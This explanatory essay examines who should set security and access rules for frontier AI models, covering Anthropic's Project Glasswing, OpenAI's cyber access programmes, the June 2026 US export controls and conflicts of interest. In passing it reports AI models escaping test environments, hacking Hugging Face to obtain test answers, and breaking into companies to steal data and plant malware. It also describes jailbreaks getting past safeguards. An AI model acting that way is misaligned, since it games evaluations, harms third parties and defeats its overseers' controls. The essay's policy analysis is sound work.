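# Should AI companies set their own security and access rules?

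## Security rules, access rules and the companies that would write them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, though people dispute where to draw the line. The best known come from three American developers, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). By 2026 such models could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used one such flaw to escape a test environment, then hacked into Hugging Face, an outside AI company, to get the answers to the test. Someone therefore has to decide who may use these abilities and how well protected a model must be before a company builds or releases it. In 2026 the developers made many of these decisions themselves and began planning a joint standards body to make more.

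The objection to letting AI companies set these rules is that a few developers would decide who is trusted and what is secure, and would profit from those decisions.

An access rule decides which people, firms or countries may use a model or its restricted functions. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model to the public and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) treats that choice as a public decision made by a private company.

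A security rule decides what protections a developer or system must have to count as secure. For example, it might set how badly a model's safeguards can fail before the developer has to hold the model back. The United States had no agreed threshold for this in June 2026, when Amazon flagged a "jailbreak", a way to trick a model past its built-in safeguards, and the government eventually put export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that industry and government did not agree on how severe a jailbreak must be to raise the alarm, and one unnamed source thought a shared scale might have avoided the controls. A security rule can also serve as an access rule if a developer sells only to customers who meet its security standard.

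### Who could write the rules

The possible arrangements run from private to public. At the private end, one company writes its own policy, as Anthropic did in April. The company can act immediately, but it can reverse itself just as quickly. Stanger cites Facebook's Oversight Board as a warning. Facebook set up the board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for content decisions, and it received more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

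Companies can also agree on rules among themselves. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments on matters such as testing models before release. No law obliged them to follow through. When a reporter for TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy* asked all seven what they had done, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Inflection did not reply. (Silence toward a reporter doesn't prove inaction, but nobody outside had the power to insist on an answer.)

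A self-regulatory organisation under a public regulator is further along the scale. An industry runs or funds the organisation, which writes and enforces rules for its members, and a government agency can overrule it. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models for testing before release, and models would eventually have to pass to be deployed in the United States. Without a public regulator above it, such a body would amount to an agreement among companies.

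The most public option is for a legislature to make the rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would license "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Companies would still write some of the rules, since the verifiers would be judging the companies' own frameworks.

Government involvement does not guarantee public rules, either. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to certain frontier models. The National Security Agency picks the models through a classified process, and Stanger writes that officials privately shared the implementing framework with a handful of companies.

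### What the developers stand to gain

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because it had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. US rules require an audit of the full-year accounts in such a filing but not of half-year ones, so the 2026 figure is probably unaudited. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites Bloomberg for a newer figure of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which is probably unaudited too.

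The share offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day. At that price, the same share count gives a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. The seven founders own about 10%, a holding that The Korea Times values at nearly $150 billion at the offer price in *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

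OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. In June it filed confidentially for a listing, which it later pushed to 2027. Its latest reported annualised revenue, which scales a short period up to a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below an internal target. That figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualised, would come to about $67 billion. Reports of OpenAI's sales have also changed. AI shares fell in October after one report put its annualised revenue much lower than investors had believed, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. OpenAI's March funding round valued it at $852 billion, according to Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI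 files for IPO*. By December it was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having earlier aimed for $1.4 trillion.

Google's interest is harder to isolate because Gemini is part of Alphabet, which was worth $3.49 trillion on 16 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Google also owns 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owns 14.6%, but neither holding carries a vote. Lichtenberg (2026), citing the final prospectus, reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that these holdings were worth about $147 billion and $161 billion at the offer price.

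Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*. ITWeb's *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* cites unnamed market watchers who say that a revenue-sharing deal also gives Microsoft a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the November offering. Amazon, which also has a stake in Anthropic, has committed $50 billion to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*.

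Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. If all these companies sat on a rule-making body, its members would not be independent rivals monitoring one another.

The trading ties matter as much as the shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years, and about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar on 2025 sales. Google can therefore earn a fee when Anthropic's access rules admit a customer, but it can also gain a Gemini customer when they turn one away, so it is hard to say how these interests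 would influence Google's judgement. Anthropic's prospectus calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". OpenAI also has a direct interest in access rules, since its spokesperson named cybersecurity among its "significant new commercial opportunities".

Anthropic's defence rests partly on its legal form. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. On listing day the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

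Amazon cannot vote down an Anthropic safeguard that costs it sales, which offers some protection. But Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and thezvi reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit holds roughly 26% of it. Neither company's structure gives competitors, or customers the company has refused, a way to appeal.

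### Three complaints that critics run together

One complaint is that companies will set rules too weak to protect the public. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make this case in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, citing the summer's security failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time. The public learned of these failures because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman has an interest in the remedy because he heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, but the gap he and Hadfield describe exists regardless of his motives.

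Other critics fear rules that are too hard for smaller companies to follow. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget during the Biden administration that only large companies could afford the safety-test reporting that the president's executive order required. She also pointed out that none of the 23 members of a federal AI safety board came from a smaller AI company. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that large firms would press for requirements that small ones could not meet. Litan's example suggests that rules can burden small companies even when a government issues them.

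Stanger allows that Anthropic may have acted responsibly in April, but she objects that a single private firm made such a consequential decision with no public deliberation and no structure to hold it to account. Meeting her objection would take a different decision-maker, not just a better rule. One obvious reply is that companies choose their customers every day and nobody calls it government. That reply works fairly well for a company's policy on its own product. It is much weaker when several companies write a rule that binds a competitor who never agreed to it, or when a regulator makes their rule a condition of entering the market.

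It matters which complaint a critic is making, because the remedies conflict. Stricter testing addresses the worry that the rules are too weak, but may make things worse for small firms. Exempting small firms helps them, but may weaken the rules. A legislature could answer the objection that companies lack the authority to set these rules, yet still pass a rule that is both too weak and too hard on small firms.

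### How a rule can be too weak and too costly at once

The complaints about weakness and about harshness can both be true, because a rule can impose a heavy burden while protecting little, and that burden can fall very unevenly.

Economists call the two halves of the problem regulatory capture and raising rivals' costs. Regulatory capture, classically described by George Stigler in 1971, is the bending of rules or regulators toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator that depends on an industry for information and staff can come to see problems as the industry does. Raising rivals' costs, a phrase popularized by Steven Salop and David Scheffman in 1983, means gaining an advantage through rules or practices that burden competitors more than oneself. A firm can gain this way even if its own costs rise, provided it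 wins enough business from competitors whose costs rise more. A single rule can both favor the industry over the public and favor some firms in the industry over others.

Suppose a rule makes every developer of frontier models, whatever its size, spend $20 million a year on a security certificate. That would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $40 billion and 20% for one that brings in $100 million.

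| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of the certificate | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 20% |
| Profit before the rule, at a 15% margin | $6 billion | $15 million |
| Profit after the rule | $5.98 billion | loss of $5 million |

The small developer pays 400 times as large a share of its revenue, and it probably closes or never enters the market. If the certificate covers only written procedures and nobody tests the models themselves, the same rule removes a competitor and gives the public very little for the money.

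The large developer would lose money if the rule drove out only one small rival. Even if it took over all of that rival's sales at the same margin, it would gain $15 million a year, which is less than the $20 million it pays. The rule would be worth it if it drove out two such rivals, or stopped one that was about to grow. If the large developer already did the certified work for its own reasons, the rule would cost it almost nothing extra, and it would profit from the loss of any rival. That last case seems most likely to cause trouble in practice, because companies that write a standard tend to start from what they already do.

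A lopsided burden is still weak evidence of capture by itself. The damage a model can do depends on its abilities, and a firm with $100 million in revenue might build a dangerous one. If so, safety may simply cost 20% of its revenue. It becomes reasonable to suspect capture when a cheaper design, such as a fee that rises with revenue or a shared testing laboratory, would protect the public equally well and whoever wrote the rule passed it over. Researchers have studied whether companies do steer standards in this way, including in Europe's AI standards committee.

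### The case for letting companies write them

Developers know things that governments mostly don't. Fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government, according to Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, quoted by Axios. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office for AI testing and standards, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the office needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under the president's AI plan. Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, which is about as much every seven hours as the office's annual budget.

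Companies also hold evidence that nobody else has, such as test logs, records of failed safeguards and unreleased models. Anthropic could find its three break-ins because it had the records to search. Companies cannot safely publish some of this evidence, since a full account of how a safeguard failed would show others how to break it.

Freedman and Hadfield draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If only the company can see the evidence, it alone can decide what the public hears, so they propose that licensed outsiders do the evaluating. They add that outside organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, already have much of the skill required. Expertise and evidence are good reasons to include developers in drafting rules, but weaker reasons to let them make the final decision, because a government can pay for expertise and a law can require companies to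 open their records.

Outsiders have a harder time acting as quickly as a company can. Anthropic restricted its model in April. The executive order came in June, its voluntary framework wasn't due until August, and by July Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model can withhold the model the same day. Even someone who accepts every complaint above therefore has reason to leave that first decision with the company, and to argue instead about how soon someone else should review it.

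## Who is admitted to restricted models: Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected partners. A developer can take longer to decide whom to admit than whether to withhold a model, and it can tell applicants how it chooses among them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic justified the restriction by pointing to the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by launch day Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely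 used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that an Anthropic blog post, leaked before the launch, warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic responded by giving defenders access first. The outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access.

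Anthropic chose all of them. The closest thing to a published criterion was its description of the 40-odd others as organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". It announced no selection procedure and no way for an organisation it left out to appeal. It said that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be a better place for the work.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash if the price it sets is higher than the cost of running the model. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. At that rate, $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens if the partners spent it only on output. The credits provide a lot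 of free security work, and they are also a generous trial of a product that the partners would later have to pay for.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing and gave a clearer idea of how it chooses members. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the company did not list.

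Outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied the standard, because it would not name the new members or even their countries, as IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reported. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the Financial Times had identified two of them as NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic may have good reason to keep the names secret, since attackers could use a list of members to learn which companies were finding holes in their own code. But it could still have published its security requirements or the number of organisations it turned down.

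By then organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand expected to need the tools.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers:

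- Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware. Company security teams, small security firms and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can qualify, and Anthropic aims to reply within a few days.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations can apply, and a review may take a few weeks.
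- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Existing Glasswing members moved directly into Specialized Access, the most privileged tier, and needed no new approval for the models they already used. Some of that tier's members are therefore there because of choices Anthropic made in April and June, and it did not disclose most of its reasons.

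A user's access tier makes a large difference to what they can do with the same model. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5, a model it sells to the public, on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the programme, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model completed four attempts under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access. Part of that gap is intended, because Defense Access doesn't cover simulated attacks. Still, a security tester whose application is delayed has a far weaker tool than a competitor who has been admitted.

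### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began with individual users rather than important organisations. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief UK reported that the expansion would admit thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had tuned for defensive work and that refused fewer requests. OpenAI later offered a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails on similar terms.

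An unknown researcher could at least apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, which was not possible with Glasswing in April. How OpenAI handled applications is less clear. OpenAI says access should depend on who is using the system, how they are using it and what signals of trust are available. That principle is sensible, but an applicant could not use it to predict a decision.

Businesses and security practitioners apply through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's form, *Request Daybreak Access*, lists two requirements for joining: applicants must fill it in completely and accurately, and they must be willing to answer further questions before and after they get access. An applicant who meets both still cannot tell whether OpenAI will approve them. OpenAI also acknowledges on the form that its checks will not prevent all misuse, and says they work alongside its other safeguards.

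### The same model with and without filters

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. When a Fable user asks for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, those safeguards pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too.

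Anthropic has kept the arrangement since. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and vetted users pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

In April the public had no access to the restricted model. From June, the split let anyone use it through Fable's filter, so a jailbreak that got past the filter would also bypass the admissions policy. Anthropic could therefore lose control of the dangerous functions even if it vetted every Mythos customer perfectly.

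OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, in much the same way. It classed Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" cyber risk, the highest level on its own scale. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said at launch that it would widen access through Daybreak. OpenAI therefore defined the risk level, decided that Astra had reached it, and chose who could use the model without limits.

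| Programme | Who decides | Published criteria | Appeal | Outside check on admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Anthropic | How much damage an attack on the member's code could do; security requirements that Anthropic did not list | None announced | None announced at launch; in late June the US government approved the users of Mythos 5 |
| Cyber Verification Program (from October 2026) | Anthropic | Type of organisation and type of work, by tier | None announced | The US government, for Specialized Access |
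| Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak | OpenAI | Verified identity and professional use | None announced | None announced as a standing rule; OpenAI told the government who its GPT-5.6 partners were |

### The objections

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that no regulator could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview. It grants that Anthropic's choices look reasonable but warns that the next company's may not be. The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks but doesn't specify by how much. California's and New York's laws require developers to disclose what their models can do but give no official the power to halt a release. The article proposes a regulator that can test a model before it goes on general sale and pause the release if the danger exceeds a threshold set in advance by law.

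A power to pause releases would settle whether Mythos Preview should have gone on sale, but not who should have it in the meantime. That second decision gave some companies access their competitors lacked.

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues that companies and governments have turned access into a national security matter, which lets a small group decide it without the debate and disclosure that ordinary politics would demand. She doesn't object to tiers as such, and lists good reasons for them, such as vetting experts and controlling where they use the model. She asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what a rejected applicant can do about the decision. Judging by the table, the developers set the tiers and publish the criteria in outline, and a rejected applicant can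 only apply again. Some security researchers who were admitted said they could not tell what kind of access they had or how much testing it allowed.

Others object on competition grounds. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, argued in April 2026 that Glasswing might break the American law against agreements that restrain trade. ProMarket added that AI firms have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting their models. AI Central itself emphasizes exclusivity, because joining Glasswing was the way to get Mythos Preview.

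Exclusive access mattered more for some members than for others. When a bank scans its own systems, other banks lose little. But CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products in competition with many firms that Anthropic did not pick. Rubrik, a data management company, joined in June and promptly announced that it was using the model on its own platform. Membership may also bring influence. SecurityBrief New Zealand observed that large banks and security vendors might use OpenAI's programme to shape how such tools are governed.

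The advantage shrank as the programmes grew. A small security firm that had no way to join Glasswing in April could apply for Defense Access in October. But six months is a long time in this market, and nobody has measured how much business the early members won because of their earlier access.

### Did defenders need a head start?

The best reply to all of these critics is that the alternatives were worse. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the software's maintainers. If it had given the model to nobody, the flaws would have remained until another developer built an equivalent. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Giving maintainers of widely used code early access also helps people who never see the model, because a repair to Linux protects everyone who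 runs it.

This reply depends on the model being as capable as Anthropic said. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but some of the evidence does not rest on its word alone. Maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had patched the three showcase flaws by launch day, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real. Between April and July, Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the partners' figure comes from a survey for which only 33 organisations supplied data. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports Anthropic's view that the true number is at least five times higher.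 Anthropic extrapolated that estimate from members who chose to answer, who may well have been the heaviest users.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, soon made similar claims. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI previewed its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in late June, it emphasised that the model's strongest gains were in cybersecurity, specifically in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI had as much reason as Anthropic to overstate its model's abilities, and those gains do not prove that Sol matched Mythos Preview. But they are consistent with Anthropic's forecast that other developers would soon catch up.

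Within weeks of the launch, reports emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Just Security.

By October, defenders had released more than 9,300 patches, against about 135,000 known flaws. One patch can close several flaws, so the backlog is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, but it is still very large. Anthropic had already said in June that the bottleneck was no longer finding flaws but checking, reporting and repairing them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, for open-source software, where volunteers do much of the repair work.

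So the head start was useful, and defenders would have benefited from a longer one. That supports delaying general release and prioritizing widely used code, but it doesn't justify vague admission rules or denying rejected applicants a second review. In April, Anthropic could have published a rule like the 100-million-person criterion it gave in June, and asked someone outside the company to hear complaints, without delaying any scans.

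### When the government decided: June 2026

Within two months of Just Security's complaint that no government could have stopped Anthropic, the US government barred the company from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic received the order in a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the models launched. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

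Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Customers kept access to its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The trigger was the jailbreak Amazon had reported. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and played it down. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it found a few minor, already known problems that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick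 wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he did not mention the jailbreak.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lawfare explained that the department can impose such a requirement by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and skips the usual public comment.

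Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but other lawyers had more doubts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be odd if it already had that power. A rule about spies in particular countries is also a strange basis for an order that applied equally to a software developer in Toronto.

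Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* addresses the hardest step in the argument, which is whether giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users only send prompts and receive answers. They never see the model's code or trained parameters. The government's best response is that access might still count as release because it allows "distillation", in which someone puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains a copy on the answers. However, the same regulations exempt finished software from this rule, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If finished software is exempt despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's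 answers a controlled release.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later.

#### How it ended

Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. These were over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days by the law firm Spencer Fane's count in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic was still negotiating access for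 Glasswing's other American members and its foreign ones, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique 99.9% of the time. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filter. CyberScoop noted that it would also block a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government more testing before future releases.

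OpenAI also had to delay the general release of its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June it released them to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said in its launch post that it did this at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at 20. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of approval to become the "long-term default".

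#### Was the government impartial?

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Anthropic then received an order with a threat of criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

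The government also slowed down OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, over GPT-5.6 in the same month, which counts against revenge as the only motive. OpenAI consented, but it had just seen what could happen to a company without the government's approval, so we can learn little from its consent about how free it was to refuse. A real security concern could explain everything the government did, and so could a security concern combined with a grudge. The government never published its reasoning, so outsiders have no good way to tell which it was. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

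Anthropic protested that the government should be able to block unsafe releases only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Glasswing would probably not have met that standard in April. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that declines to sell a product is not threatening anyone with prosecution. But an organisation that needs the model to check its own code is affected in much the same way whether the company or the government denies it access.

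The government's decision could be challenged in ways that Anthropic's decision to leave an organisation out of Glasswing could not. Legion LegalTech could go to court, members of Congress could send Lutnick questions, as they did in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and Kessler had to answer some questions in a public hearing. These checks came late, and it's not clear that any of them changed the outcome.

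### The lesson outside the United States

Foreign customers lost access to a product overnight because of a dispute between an American company and the American government. The order put them in the same category as hostile intelligence services.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, used this to support his case at a G7 summit days later. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) argued that a country that rents its AI can lose it if company policy or geopolitics changes. He wants countries to control the model, the data and the machines it runs on. His co-founder Nick Frosst had made a similar point in an interview recorded before the order, which appears in BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*. Frosst said that a technology from one country is not a foundation to build on if that country sometimes shuts off access.

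Both men had products to sell. Cohere installs its models on the customer's own computers and cannot switch them off, and it reported a "huge number" of inquiries after the order. But their argument doesn't depend on their motives. Anyone who had built Fable 5 into a hospital system or a factory in June could see that neither Anthropic's good intentions nor their own country's friendship with the United States had protected them.

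The European Commission had also just announced measures on technological sovereignty, and a group of British firms including BAE Systems planned a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to RUSI. Hurel expects restrictions like June's to push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models too.

Independence on this scale is expensive. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Epoch AI that put the United States and China's combined share of the world's AI computing power at about 90%. Gomez accepts that most countries will never own every part of an AI system. He proposes that democracies form alliances and back a few "champions", presumably including Cohere. Cohere had agreed in April to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha, two months after Canada and Germany launched a joint technology alliance.

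A few allied champions would still have great influence over who gets which models, although customers who run a model themselves, such as hospitals, would keep what they had. But nobody could take the model away from a criminal who obtained a copy either, which is also true of open-weight models.

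## Whether a model with public weights can count as secure

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, anyone can download the model, change it and run it without the developer knowing. Whether such a model counts as secure depends on how a rule defines the word. Some open-weight models will pass if the rule requires that testers could not turn the model to dangerous uses. If the rule instead requires that the developer can watch how people use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it, every open-weight model will fail, including the harmless ones. A small developer might raise the money for an expensive certificate, but it can't meet this second requirement after publishing the weights, because it can't recall the copies people have made.

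A security rule for advanced AI can require a developer to protect the weights from theft, monitor how people use the model, keep the power to withdraw access, and build safeguards that users cannot remove.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, the most expensive part of developing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits.

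RAND proposed five security levels and defined each by the attackers that a system could probably keep out.

- SL1 stops amateurs and hackers who attack at random. It takes measures such as multifactor login and access logs.
- SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. The developer keeps the weights only on servers, guards its data centres and has outsiders review its security.
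- SL3 stops crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team tries to break in.
- SL4 and SL5 deal with still more capable attackers. A system at SL5 can withstand a top-priority operation by the world's best state hackers.

AI companies had a large part in developing this scale. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and another four had worked at one. But RAND wrote the levels itself and called them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

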